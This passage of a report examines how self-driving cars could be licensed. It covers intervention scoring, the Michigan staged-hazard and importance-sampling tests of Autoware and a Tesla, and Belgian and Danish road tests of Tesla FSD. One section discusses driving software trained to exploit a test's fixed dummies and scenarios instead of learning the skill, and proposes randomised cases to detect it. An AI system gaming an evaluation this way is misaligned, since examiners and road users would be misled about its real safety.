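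Nevada's examiners were licensing officials, who know what ordinary traffic looks like and what a nervous beginner does wrong. They are less well placed to judge whether a car stopped in time because its software detected the pedestrian early or because the pedestrian happened to step back. An engineer could find out from the car's recordings. Licensing staff would also have to get used to grading the vehicle's actions, since under American guidance for examiners, available from SWOV, they grade the applicant's instead. German examiners have an advantage because they are engineers and already mark what assistance systems do.

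Cummings proposed going beyond a pair of examiners by having NHTSA bring manufacturers, suppliers, programmers and academics together to agree on the tests, because in 2018 nobody on the agency's staff would have understood how to set them up. The agency would gain expertise, but the companies would help write the tests for their own products.

Countries also differ on whether anyone outside the company examines the vehicle. According to Fortune (2024), Henry Liu of the University of Michigan says that Europe and China already have third-party tests, while the United States relies on companies to certify themselves. Liu expects a basic test to help developers by reducing resistance from cities. Companies confident enough to deploy on a large scale should find it easy, though Liu concedes that no test could prevent every crash.

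In China and Singapore, as in Nevada, a car must pass an official test before a trial with people on board may begin on public roads. Chinese national rules from 2018 required an independent body to check 14 functions on a closed site, including responses to traffic lights and pedestrians and the handover to a human driver. Singapore's Land Transport Authority has used a test track at Nanyang Technological University for a similar purpose. Examiners on these closed sites can choose the situations and repeat them exactly, but the sites have no ordinary traffic. In Las Vegas, Breslow and Wojcik had to mark the car on whatever it met, including a bicycle and a running pedestrian that nobody had planned.

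### When somebody takes over

Until an authority trusts the car, the examination needs a safety driver, a trained employee who supervises the test vehicle from inside it. An intervention is any moment at which this person takes over from the system or corrects it. In the German test for people, the drive ends if the instructor has to brake or steer to prevent an accident. Applying that rule to a car is simple, and nobody can then claim a pass that depended on help. But interventions happen for different reasons:

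- The safety driver prevents a collision.
- The system reaches the end of its domain and hands over in good time, as designed.
- The system gives up in a situation that it should be able to handle, as the Prius did at the construction work.
- The safety driver takes over as a precaution, and nobody knows what the car would have done.

A collision that only the safety driver prevented should end any test. A planned handover is normal at Level 3, but a Level 4 car should stop safely by itself. A system that does not complete an everyday task is not ready to drive unsupervised, though it may be good enough for further testing.

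Precautionary takeovers are hard to score. Failing the car for every intervention gives the safety driver a reason to wait too long, which endangers people on the road, but ignoring precautionary takeovers lets a cautious employee hide the car's worst driving. German learners may repeat a basic manoeuvre once, and the examiner could similarly send the car back to the junction where the takeover happened. Engineers can also use the recordings to estimate what the car would have done without the takeover, but they can't be certain because other drivers would have reacted to it.

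Google lobbied not to have to report handovers that happened as expected, but California's DMV disagreed, according to Harris's reports, which Popular Science's *Google vs The DMV* summarises. Google had a point, since a planned handover is not a malfunction, but a regulator who sees only the unexpected handovers cannot tell how much of the driving a person did.

The safety driver in Nevada led the project being tested, which is hard to defend in a formal test. A driver supplied by the examiner would be more neutral but would know the car less well, and so might step in too early or too late. It may be enough to let the company supply the safety driver if the car signals every time that driver touches the pedals or steering wheel, as a German driving-school car does when the instructor uses the pedals.

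### A new eyesight test

Human eyesight rules make little sense for a car. Torque News went through the Massachusetts rules, which require 20/40 vision in at least one eye, a 120-degree horizontal field of view, no uncorrectable double vision and the ability to tell red, green and amber apart. Sivak and Schoettle expected computer vision to pass even a strict test of sharpness. They were more worried about whether it could recognise what is in the picture, such as a power line on the road or a flooded underpass. No American state tested people for this, presumably because everyone can do it.

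Licensing offices leave many abilities untested because they assume that human candidates have them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends listing the qualities assessed for a human licence, working out how to assess each in software, and then looking for the characteristics that licensing authorities assume without checking. One such assumption is that a pilot will not crash the plane on purpose. For driving, the list might include recognising a child in a carnival costume as a child.

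Cummings made the best-known proposal for adapting the human driving test to cars. She published *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* at Duke University in 2018, and a chapter with the same title appears in *Safe, Autonomous and Intelligent Vehicles*, edited by Yu, Li and colleagues (2019). She told Martin that the state certifies human drivers by their performance in an agreed set of tests, not by examining their brains cell by cell. She thought driverless cars should be certified the same way, with tests of outcomes that are flexible enough to work with new ways of writing software. She also thought the vision test should be much more stringent in the early years, because sensors such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) had serious limitations and people had already died. The test could become easier as the technology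 improved.

A workshop talk recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) helps explain Cummings's reasons. She places tasks on a scale from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. Skills can be straightforward to automate with good sensors, while expertise under high uncertainty is the hardest. A beginner's driving test mostly covers skills and rules, which are at the easier end of the scale for a machine. A machine's perception can also fail in ways that an ordinary eye test would not check. In one of her examples, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make a computer classify it as a speed-limit sign, though a person still recognizes it.

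EMSNow's *Two European Research Groups Launch Certification Systems for AI* reports that TÜV SÜD, one of the organisations that examine German learners, and the research centre DFKI launched a project to develop a "roadworthiness test" for algorithms, with a platform for validating individual AI modules. This approach starts from the modules rather than from outcomes, so it is closer to the cell-by-cell inspection that Cummings considers unnecessary for people. It could reveal a weakness that a short drive never triggers. But a car can recognise every pedestrian and still brake too late, so module testing makes more sense as an addition to the drive than as a replacement.

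Cummings's recent experiments come close to a practical vision test. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she describes sending cars at 40 miles per hour (about 64 km/h) towards an inflatable pedestrian on a test track, with their driver assistance switched on. Her team repeated the test a couple of hundred times and found that one system on the market could not reliably detect the dummy.

An optician checks a learner's eyesight once, but a machine's vision test needs many runs. Suppose a system fails to detect the dummy in one run out of 50 on average. It would pass a single run 98 per cent of the time, but would pass 200 independent runs in a row less than 2 per cent of the time. An examiner would therefore learn almost nothing about such a fault from one successful run.

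### A theory test, if it needs one

Sivak and Schoettle thought the theory test would be the easy part, since engineers could program in every state's handbook and GPS would identify the state the car was in. Today an authority could put the questions to some systems directly. *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (2024) presents a benchmark for large vision-language models, which process images and text together. It draws on driving handbooks and on mostly multiple-choice test questions from 15 countries.

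Such an examination would be quick and cheap to repeat after every update. However, only systems that can answer questions could take it, and the questions may have been in their training data. A system could also answer correctly that a driver must give way at a certain sign and still fail to detect the sign in the rain. People take the theory test first partly because it is dangerous to teach them the rules on a busy road. A car can instead be tested on whether it obeys the rules at thousands of simulated junctions, which seems more informative.

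Deciding which rules the car should obey is more difficult. Human drivers slightly exceed the speed limit, roll through stop signs and leave smaller gaps than they should. Sivak and Schoettle quote a warning that merging at the speed limit into much faster traffic is dangerous, and mention a Google car that kept circling a roundabout. By 2015, engineers were making their cars drive more like people, cutting corners, edging into intersections and crossing double yellow lines. Sivak and Schoettle asked whether a car would then pass a test by obeying the law or by disobeying it. An official examiner can hardly reward an offence, and in most cases doesn't need to, because the German catalogue already penalises needless hesitation without excusing speeding. But a car that waits half an hour behind a broken-down van because of a solid line is not useful. The authority should decide such cases before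 the test, so that every manufacturer knows what the car is expected to do.

Eyesight and theory tests do not assess the maturity of judgement that a minimum age is supposed to guarantee. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that any predetermined test will struggle to assess common sense and the handling of novel situations. Human licensing covers these indirectly, through age, supervised instruction and a brief look by an examiner, and this works because people have long experience of how other people mature. The paper finds no way to measure maturity of judgement in a machine by testing alone. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating autonomous vehicles*, similarly argue that a simple road test is enough only because of what everyone assumes about human abilities. The objection seems right, and it limits what any of these design choices can achieve. The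 test is still useful, because a car that cannot pass a basic examination should not be on the road, however mature its judgement.

### Three stages in the Netherlands

The Dutch work on a "software" licence for cars followed a call by transport minister Van Nieuwenhuizen in 2018. It divides the examination into simulation, a closed track and the public road. Simulation can cover far more situations than any drive and endangers nobody, but its results depend on the quality of the simulator. Google once asked regulators to accept simulation in place of track tests, according to Popular Science. The Dutch order is safer because each stage can expose errors in the one before. If a car brakes smoothly for a simulated cyclist but harshly for a dummy on the track, the examiners know that something is wrong with the simulation or the car before the car meets real cyclists. The public road comes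 last and adds situations that nobody thought to simulate.

This takes both engineers at the RDW, the vehicle authority, who can judge whether a simulation is credible, and driving examiners at the CBR, who know how to mark a drive in traffic. The national taskforce on automated driving also includes the infrastructure and justice ministries, the police, the public prosecution service and Rijkswaterstaat, which manages the national roads. In its letter of May 2026, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat mentioned the joint RDW–CBR assessment frameworks only in a footnote, as work in progress, and set out no criteria for them. The legal standard of a careful and competent driver was clear by then, but a manufacturer could not yet look up how many hesitations or late stops would mean a fail.

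Examiners may soon have more vehicles to practise on. In March 2026 the ministry invited companies to bid for pilots with automated vehicles in public transport and freight, and it expected to award the contracts within the year. It wants the pilots to lead to everyday services and to keep the risk at today's level. Each vehicle must have a safety driver who can take control, but Dutch rules allow that person to supervise remotely. An examiner in the back seat could not see a remote takeover, so the car would have to signal it.

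The ministry is also preparing a law to widen the options for testing. It has to settle who assesses which application, what role the safety driver has, and how the RDW, the CBR, road managers and the police exchange data. The work has taken longer than the ministry expected, and in May it was aiming to open the draft for public consultation before the end of 2026.

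## Testing responses to staged hazards

The Dutch assessment frameworks were still unfinished in May 2026, but a group at the University of Michigan had already published detailed criteria for one part of the assessment, how a car reacts to danger. An ordinary test drive reveals little about this because most candidates never meet a car that swerves into their lane or a child who runs into the road during half an hour of traffic. Michigan records about three crashes per million miles (1.6 million kilometres) of driving, so an examiner who waited for hazards to arise by chance would need far more driving than any test can include.

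The Michigan researchers, led by Henry Liu, stage the hazards themselves. Their *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes two tests. The Driver Licensing Test puts a car through short staged scenes, and the Driving Intelligence Test sends it on whole trips through simulated traffic. In October 2026 the group published a revised version as two papers, Part I on the method and Part II on the results, and renamed the Driver Licensing Test the Behavioral Competency Test. Fortune reported in 2024 that Liu wants the federal government to require a national test. In February 2026 he asked Congress to fund research towards a national safety framework, according to Mcity (2026), the university's test centre.

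### Fourteen scenarios

The Driver Licensing Test has 14 scenarios for daytime city driving, in sunny or cloudy weather, on roads with a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h). In most of them, the test car meets one other road user, such as a car that turns left across its path or a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

The researchers chose scenarios that match common crash types. The 2025 paper puts the scenarios' coverage at 71.5 per cent of the crash types seen in city driving. Part II gives a lower figure, 63.3 per cent of all crashes reported in 2021 in Washtenaw County, where the university is. Both figures are generous, because they count every head-on crash as covered if one scenario involves an oncoming car. The remaining third or so presumably includes many crashes with no second road user, such as a car sliding off a wet bend.

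### A cut-in, step by step

In the cut-in scenario, a car in the next lane moves over in front of the test car. The testers treat the test car as a black box they cannot control, so they control the other car. They define each case by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move sideways. From then on, the other car keeps a constant speed and follows a smooth curve into the lane without reacting to anything.

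The researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic, to find out which cut-ins happen on real roads and how hard human drivers braked. For every combination of gap and speed, they then calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision and sorted the cases by comparing it with how hard people brake.

A simplified version of the calculation, which ignores the time the lane change takes, needs only one formula:

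required braking = (speed difference)² ÷ (2 × gap)

Suppose the test car is doing 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) and the other car moves in at 4.3 m/s, so the test car is closing at 4 m/s. With a gap of 4 metres, it has to brake at 4² ÷ (2 × 4) = 2 m/s², which is noticeable but ordinary. With a gap of 1.5 metres, it needs 5.3 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The table shows all five risk levels, with the thresholds from Part II and the gaps that would produce them in this example.

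| Risk level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Compared with human drivers in cut-ins | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | up to 0.27 | the gentlest fifth | over 30 m |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | ordinary braking | 4.1 to 30 m |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | among the hardest tenth | 1.8 to 4.1 m |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | the hardest hundredth | 1.1 to 1.8 m |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 | more than tyres can manage on a dry road | under 1.1 m |

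The researchers leave out trivial cases, which any car would pass, and infeasible ones, which no driver could. They draw test cases from the other three levels, most densely from the high-risk one. Part II uses 36 cut-in cases. Each case runs three times because the software and the test equipment both vary between runs. A collision in any run fails the case, which in turn fails the scenario and the whole test.

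That rule is strict for the test as a whole but fairly lenient for each scenario. The 14 scenarios contain 783 cases, for a total of 2,349 runs. A car that crashed in one run in a thousand would pass all 108 cut-in runs about 90 per cent of the time, but would pass the entire test less than 10 per cent of the time.

Thirty-six cases cannot cover every possible cut-in, so Part I assumes that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. It assumes that this holds over a wide range for easy cases and a narrow range for hard ones. From this the researchers calculate a confidence level, and they generate enough cases to reach 95 per cent. That figure is reliable only if the assumption holds, which is reasonable to expect for brakes and tyres but less so for software.

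### Making rare events common

The Driving Intelligence Test starts from a simulated copy of the Mcity test track, with a stretch of main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. At every moment, each simulated driver on these roads has a small chance of overlooking a nearby road user for a while. The researchers adjusted these chances until the simulated traffic crashed in similar ways to real traffic in Michigan and about as often (2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00).

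Realistic traffic is nearly always safe, so it is a slow way to find faults. At each moment, the program therefore looks for the vehicle that could do the most harm to the test car. For each vehicle, it multiplies the chance that a driver would make a certain move by the chance that the move would cause a crash, then adds up the results for all possible moves. It makes the dangerous moves of the vehicle with the highest total up to 3,000 times as likely, with a ceiling of 10 per cent at junctions and 1 per cent elsewhere, while the other vehicles drive normally.

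Simply counting crashes in such traffic would make any car look terrible. The researchers correct for this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method that gives each simulated trip a weight:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × P(A | xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

n is the number of trips, and xᵢ is everything the surrounding traffic does on trip i. P(A | xᵢ) is the chance of a crash on that trip, in practice 1 if the car crashed and 0 if not. P(x) is the probability of that traffic behavior in ordinary driving, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation. If the program interferes several times on one trip, the corrections are multiplied together.

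Suppose that in ordinary traffic somebody runs a red light in front of the test car on one lap in 10,000, and that the program raises this to one lap in 10. Each lap with a red-light runner then gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 laps the car would meet about 100 red-light runners. If it hit 20 of them, the raw rate would be one crash per 50 laps, but the weighted estimate would be 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002 crashes per lap, or one per 50,000 laps. Ordinary simulation would need about a million laps to produce the same 20 crashes.

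Now suppose the car also crashes once on a lap where nobody ran a red light. That lap has a weight of 0.9999 ÷ 0.9, about 1.11, so this crash adds 0.0011 to the estimate, more than 50 times as much as the other 20 crashes together. The large difference is correct, because a car that crashes in normal traffic is far more dangerous than one that sometimes fails to avoid a red-light runner. But one unlucky lap can swing the result, so the test still needs a lot of laps.

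The weights correct for the program's interference, but not for errors in the model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers overlooked red lights twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimate for that kind of crash would be half what it should be. The program also chooses dangerous moves using a model of human driving as a stand-in for the test car, so it finds situations that are dangerous for people. A situation that confuses only software is still counted correctly if it happens, but the program does not make it happen more often.

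### How Autoware did

The group ran both tests on Autoware, open-source software for automated driving. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in 2025. One passage in the 2025 paper gives the number of passes as eight, but that is the number of failures in the results table. Autoware passed six again in Part II, but a different six. The 2025 figures below count cases, and the 2026 figures count runs, with three runs per case.

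| Scenario | Collisions, 2025 (cases) | Collisions, 2026 (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0 of 108 |
| Following the car ahead | 0 of 40 | 0 of 120 |
| Car in the next lane drifts over | 7 of 46 | 0 of 108 |
| Oncoming car drifts over | 51 of 51 | 109 of 153 |
| Other car turns left across the test car's path | 21 of 57 | 165 of 297 |
| Test car turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 7 of 273 |
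| Other car turns right in front of the test car | 39 of 72 | 6 of 216 |
| Test car turns right | 11 of 37 | 36 of 111 |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 26 of 33 | 78 of 99 |
| Pedestrian uses a crossing | 0 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
| Test car joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 8 of 120 |
| Other car joins a roundabout | 55 of 74 | 102 of 222 |
| Stopped car partly blocks the lane | 0 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
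| Traffic light turns yellow | 0 of 40 | 0 of 120 |

It is unclear how much of the change comes from the software, because the researchers also changed the test cases, for instance by reducing cut-ins from 46 to 36 and increasing left turns across traffic from 53 to 91. The result for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing is more reliable, since Autoware hit them about four times out of five in both versions.

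Weak braking explains some of the collisions. In one 2025 case, the car needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s² to avoid a car turning left, but its braking peaked at 3 m/s². In another, a pedestrian stepped out almost 15 metres ahead, which the researchers rated as low-risk, but the car braked late, peaked at 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. These cases suggest that the German hard-braking exercise is more useful for automated cars than it first seems, because measuring a car's brakes does not show a vehicle authority whether the software will use them.

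The clean result for cut-ins is also somewhat suspect, because the staged cut-ins were probably gentler than their labels. At least 43 of the 108 runs were labelled high-risk, which should mean that the car had to brake at more than 4.41 m/s². The researchers later calculated the braking required in each run, and only two runs exceeded 2 m/s². By this calculation, one of those two required 4.88 m/s², but the car braked at about 2 m/s² and did not collide, so the calculation must be rough.

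In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in 936 hours of simulation. Its estimated crash rate, after weighting, was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Autoware, because the simulation counts bumps at under 8 km/h, many of which are missing from official crash statistics. But even if people had ten times as many crashes as the records show, Autoware's crash rate would still be about 100 times theirs.

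The laps also turned up faults that nobody had been looking for:

- At a small roundabout, another car edged slightly into Autoware's path, and Autoware planned a way round it, hit an internal error and stayed where it was.
- When Autoware had priority, it did not slow down for a car that was clearly about to push in, and reacted only once the car was in its path.
- While turning left on green, it stopped in the middle of the junction for a car on the cross street, because its predictions took no account of that car's red light.

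The developers fixed the roundabout fault after the researchers reported it. The fault occurred only when the two cars were in a very particular position relative to each other, so a grid of staged cases could easily have missed it. It is also evidence against the assumption that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones.

The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the system the exact position of every road user, so the collisions came from its decisions and driving. It would probably have done worse with real cameras. But Autoware is a research tool, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems like Waymo's, so the factor of 1,000 can't be used to judge the robotaxis now on the road.

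### Ten cases for a Tesla

The group also tested a production car, a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of FSD, on the real Mcity track. They used low robotic platforms that a car can drive over without damage, one carrying a dummy car and the other a dummy child. The dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and the child crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The Tesla drove at 20 mph (32 km/h) using its own cameras, and the researchers added only a GPS receiver so that the platforms could time their moves. They ran five cases of each scenario, with at least one at each risk level, and the Tesla avoided a collision in all ten.

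The Tesla's ten successes in a row are encouraging, since Autoware failed both of these scenarios. But Autoware had 396 runs in them, and ten successes are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. The Tesla drives also did not cover the other twelve scenarios, higher speeds, darkness or rain. The researchers present the drives as a demonstration that the method works on a real car.

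The result is also too old to be evidence about the software that Tesla sells today. Part II came out in October 2026 but repeats the drives with version 12.5.5 and adds none with a later version or another commercial system.

### Near misses and excessive caution

Collisions are an attractive criterion because they are easy to define and hard for a manufacturer to dispute. But German examiners mark many things that never lead to a collision, and the detailed results in Part II show how much a collision count can miss.

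Autoware passed the scenario where a car in the next lane drifts over the line, with no collisions in 108 runs. In 31 of those runs, however, its front was already past the other car's rear bumper, so the two cars were side by side with one partly in the other's lane. An examiner would probably have ended the drive at that point. When an oncoming car drifted over, Autoware never steered away in any of the 153 runs. There was no collision in 44 of them, either because the cars happened to pass each other (20 runs) or because the run ended before they met (24 runs).

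Autoware was not penalised for its caution either. It typically stayed 8.5 seconds behind a car it was following at a steady speed. At 30 km/h that is about 70 metres, whereas the German half-the-speed rule gives 15. An examiner would criticise a learner for leaving such a gap in town, and the drivers behind would object to it.

To catch such behaviour, the October version also grades each run on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. One measure is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, and less than a second counts as aggressive. Some thresholds come from law or traffic research. For example, the scale uses a gap of 0.9 seconds to the car in front because German law treats anything shorter as dangerous. The German examiners' limit, a distance in metres equal to a quarter of the speed in km/h, works out at the same figure. Other thresholds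 are the researchers' engineering judgement. The grades do not affect the result, so a car can still pass with a string of near misses. It would make sense to let the well-founded thresholds count, perhaps by treating repeated near misses as examiners treat repeated minor faults.

Deciding when a car is to blame for a collision is harder. The Michigan tests count a collision against the car even if the other driver broke the law, as when a simulated car ran a red light and hit an Autoware car that had slowed down, but not enough. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) instead hold a car responsible only for driving safely within the space that traffic rules give it, assuming that others obey the rules too. They test cars in difficult situations that a correct driver could handle, and record broken traffic rules and software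 failures as well as accidents. They found serious defects in all four open-source systems they tested, including Autoware.

Their rule is fairer to the manufacturer, and they also record broken rules, which the Michigan tests mostly don't. But people do run red lights, and human drivers avoid hitting them every day. The Michigan approach seems better for deciding whether a car is safe, provided that the hardest cases really are avoidable. The high-risk level starts where only one human driver in a hundred braked as hard, so some licensed drivers would surely fail it. It would be worth testing a group of licensed drivers on the same cases to find out how many.

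### Skills that the scenarios leave out

The 14 scenarios overlap with parts of the German catalogue, including junctions, roundabouts, obstacles and pedestrian crossings. They contain no overtaking, lane changes by the test car, acceleration lanes, level crossings or trams. They also contain no cyclists, because both pedestrian scenarios use a figure half a metre long and half a metre wide. Only the traffic-light scenario tests whether the car obeys a traffic rule, so a car that ignored stop signs and speed limits in Ann Arbor could still pass if it hit nobody in the staged scenes.

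The largest omission is anticipation. A good driver sees a car stuck behind a slow lorry, expects it to pull out, and eases off before it does. In the staged cut-in, timing starts only when the other car begins to move sideways. On the track, the robotic platform also adjusts its movement to the test car's to produce the planned gap and speeds, so a car that slows down early gains nothing. The Driving Intelligence Test does reward anticipation, since a car that stays out of blind spots will meet fewer emergencies over a whole trip.

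In *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022), Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues tested a car on a track near Paris. Its software predicted what other road users would do, and it recognised lane changes after 0.77 seconds on average, about 0.3 seconds faster than people do. The track tests mostly measured last-second reactions, so the car had few chances to use its predictions. The cyclist dummy could not turn its head, raise an arm or lean, which left the software without cues to predict its movements.

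### Training for the test

A learner who practises emergency stops because the examiner may ask for one also becomes a safer driver. Software, however, may learn the peculiarities of the test instead of the skill. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues warn that artificial intelligence can easily learn solutions tailored to strictly repeated conditions. On the tracks they describe, the dummies always look the same, move in straight lines and appear one at a time against an empty background. A system could learn to stop very well for these dummies but still be mediocre at stopping for children.

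The Michigan group published the code for both tests with the 2025 paper, so any company can run every case repeatedly. The researchers argue that random traffic makes the Driving Intelligence Test hard to game, because no two laps are alike. A company couldn't memorise a lap, but it could still train its software on millions of simulated laps, until the software was better adapted to the simulated drivers than to real ones.

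Keeping the test secret would be a poor remedy, since manufacturers need to know the standard and outsiders need to be able to check it. An authority could publish the scenarios, risk levels and marking, but draw the exact gaps and speeds at random on the day. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues also suggest changing the dummies' clothes, adding small random deviations to their paths and using several dummies at once. They also want the dummy to break off some manoeuvres, like a pedestrian who walks up to the kerb and stops, which would expose a car that has merely learned to brake whenever a dummy appears. If a car did much better on the published cases than on freshly drawn ones, the examiners would know that it had been trained for the test. Random draws would give each car slightly different cases, but German learners already accept such differences in their test routes.

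## How current systems drive when marked against the test

The Michigan scenarios mostly test whether a car hits somebody. They contain no bus lanes, school zones or no-entry signs, all of which a learner might meet in half an hour of town driving. The best evidence on how cars handle these comes from people who drove production cars on public roads in 2025 and 2026 and recorded what went wrong. Nearly all of them drove Teslas with FSD Supervised, so their results are weak evidence about other makers' driver assistance systems.

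Some of the testers have an interest in the outcome, and some of the results are reported secondhand. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) comes from a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists. Schock (2026), in *Vertrauensfrage 🚗 Tesla FSD meistert viel*, summarises an article by ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, on its test of a Tesla in Denmark. Schock is a retired Hamburg police officer who writes with the help of AI tools, so the summary may omit some details. Zheng (2026), in *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, describes work by a team at the University of Queensland. *Tesla FSD (Supervised) stuns Germany’s biggest car magazine*, from the Tesla-focused site Teslarati, retells a ride by the magazine Auto Bild.

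| Tester | Place and date | Car and software | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| johanna.be | Mostly Brussels, 20–22 July 2026 | Model 3, FSD 14.2.2.6 | About 400 km |
| ADAC | In and around Copenhagen, published by October 2026 | Tesla, version not stated | About 2 hours |
| Zheng's team | Queensland, first half of 2026 | Model Y, version not stated | Daily for over 100 days |
| Auto Bild | Berlin, late 2025 | Model 3, version not stated | One demonstration ride |

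Amateurs put Teslas through home-made driving tests in 2020 and 2021, but Tesla has since changed the software so much that the results no longer show how its current system drives.

### Speed limits around Brussels

The general speed limit in Brussels is 30 km/h, with 50 or 70 on certain major roads and 20 in home zones, which are residential streets where pedestrians have priority, according to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*. The tester, Geert van Waeg, chose 29 places where a 50 km/h road has a 30 km/h stretch, mostly near schools, and drove through them 59 times in total.

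In *Tesla FSD* (Machnig, 2026), the car ran in its standard mode, without the option that lets it exceed the speed limit by a chosen percentage, so it had not been set to speed. The weather was dry. A camera filmed the screen and the road together, and anyone can check the footage.

The Tesla exceeded the limit on 16 of the 29 stretches (55 per cent). Most reports mention an average of 44 km/h. According to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally*, this is the average of the highest speeds on those stretches, so the car was usually going more slowly. Citing the World Health Organization, johanna.be adds that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. That comparison applies to the car's highest speeds, not its usual speed.

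The difference in stopping distance is also large. If a driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h stops after about 13 metres. A car travelling at 44 km/h needs about 23 metres, and is still moving at about 42 km/h when it reaches the point where the slower car stopped.

Most of the failures came after the system had read the sign. At 15 of 21 zone signs, the screen briefly showed the correct limit of 30, but the system adopted it only three times. In some sequences the display returned to 50 after a third of a second. Van Waeg suspects that the software mistakes the zone sign for the end of a restriction. The car would have scored fairly well here on a vision test of the kind Cummings proposes, although it drove incorrectly.

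To check whether dirty or badly placed signs explained the errors, the team drove seven of the stretches in a Citroën C3 from a car-sharing fleet. Its ordinary sign recognition read all seven correctly, while the Tesla showed 30 on only one. This is the most convincing part of the study because it rules out that explanation.

An older edition of Germany's national examination guideline, the *Prüfungsrichtlinie* (2011), distinguishes between the possible faults here more clearly than the current catalogue. Unsuitable speed counts as a fault but fails the candidate only if it is repeated or combined with other faults. Ignoring a regulatory sign fails the candidate at once if it could endanger somebody. A 30 zone sign is a regulatory sign in Germany, and there are usually children near a school, so most examiners would probably end the drive. An examiner who was more lenient about the first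 stretch would have to fail the car for repeating the fault.

The study covers one car, one software version and three days, and van Waeg chose awkward places on purpose. The car exceeded the limit by less on ten further stretches in Flanders and Wallonia, though the display was wrong there too. The 55 per cent figure therefore does not apply to Belgian roads in general. This hardly matters for a driving test, since an examiner in Brussels could easily choose a route with several awkward stretches. If the Tesla had the same, independent chance of speeding on each one, it would get through three without speeding only about 9 per cent of the time.

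### Cyclists who may not be overtaken

Belgian law bans cars from overtaking cyclists in designated cycle streets and limits them to 30 km/h. The Tesla did not show the right limit in any of the six cycle streets that van Waeg tried. It showed limits of 50 or 70 km/h, and it drove at 38 and 42 km/h where nothing slowed it down. In a 600-metre cycle street in Winksele, it started to overtake the same cyclist four times, and in another street it tried twice. The tester stopped it each time.

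The *Prüfungsrichtlinie* lists breaking an overtaking ban among the faults that end a test. The car never completed the manoeuvre, so strictly it never broke the ban, and it might have dropped back by itself. But a learner whose instructor has to hold the car back four times in 600 metres has clearly not understood the rule.

The rule is local. Machnig notes that Belgium based its approval on the Dutch one, and that Dutch cycle streets have neither the limit nor the ban. Germany has the limit but no general ban on overtaking there. A car can therefore fail in Winksele for overtaking that an examiner in Aachen would accept if the car left enough room, so passing in one country does not mean the car would pass in a neighbouring one. Belgium could have noticed the problem, because its own 5,000 km test drive before approval was designed to cover cycle streets, trams and other features that differ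 from the Dutch network, according to EVWire, a news site on electric cars.

In home zones, where children may play anywhere on the street, the Tesla exceeded the 20 km/h limit in five of twelve cases, at 26 km/h on average. An examiner would treat this speeding much like the speeding in 30 km/h zones, though the excess is smaller.

The same study praises the car for generally driving cautiously around pedestrians and cyclists and often giving way to them. A German examiner would note this but would still fail the car for its speed.

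### A wrong turn in a promotional video

In June 2026 Tesla published a video of one of its cars driving itself around Copenhagen. *Musk-bommert i København* (Fruergaard, 2026) describes how the car passed a no-right-turn sign and then a no-entry sign, turned into a street the city had closed to cars, and drove over a bicycle symbol painted on the road. Tesla declined to comment to the newspaper Politiken, which first reported the mistake.

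This case is the easiest to mark because the *Prüfungsrichtlinie* names the no-entry sign, and driving past it ends the test however good the rest of the drive is. The company chose which footage to publish, and presumably nobody there noticed the mistake.

Torben Lund Kusk of the Danish motoring club FDM asked what else might happen if the car could miss so obvious a sign, for instance when somebody suddenly steps into the road. The Belgian results suggest that following signs and responding to pedestrians are fairly separate skills, since the same software version that misapplied most zone signs was careful around pedestrians. A single overall mark would hide this difference, which is a good reason to publish the list of faults with any pass or fail. Kusk also accepted that the system may prove safer than human drivers as long as the person at the wheel is attentive and ready to step in.

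### Marking the ADAC drive

ADAC's testers entered a destination in the navigation system and let the car drive, keeping their hands ready at the wheel. In about two hours, the car covered country roads, narrow lanes, city traffic, a motorway slip road and a two-lane roundabout. It confidently handled oncoming traffic on a narrow country road, chose the right lane in the roundabout and changed lanes by itself, but it broke the rules four times and parked badly.

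It is fair to let the car find its own way, even though examiners normally call out each turn for learners. The *Prüfungsrichtlinie* allowed examiners to give a destination instead to candidates who said they knew the area and agreed to it, and a car with a map is in a similar position.

The table matches each fault to the German rules, using both the 2011 guideline and the current catalogue.

| What the car did | Nearest German fault | Likely mark |
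|---|---|---|
| Drove in the wrong lane | Poor positioning, or ignoring lane markings | Minor or serious |
| Took the wrong motorway slip road | None | No fault if it was done safely |
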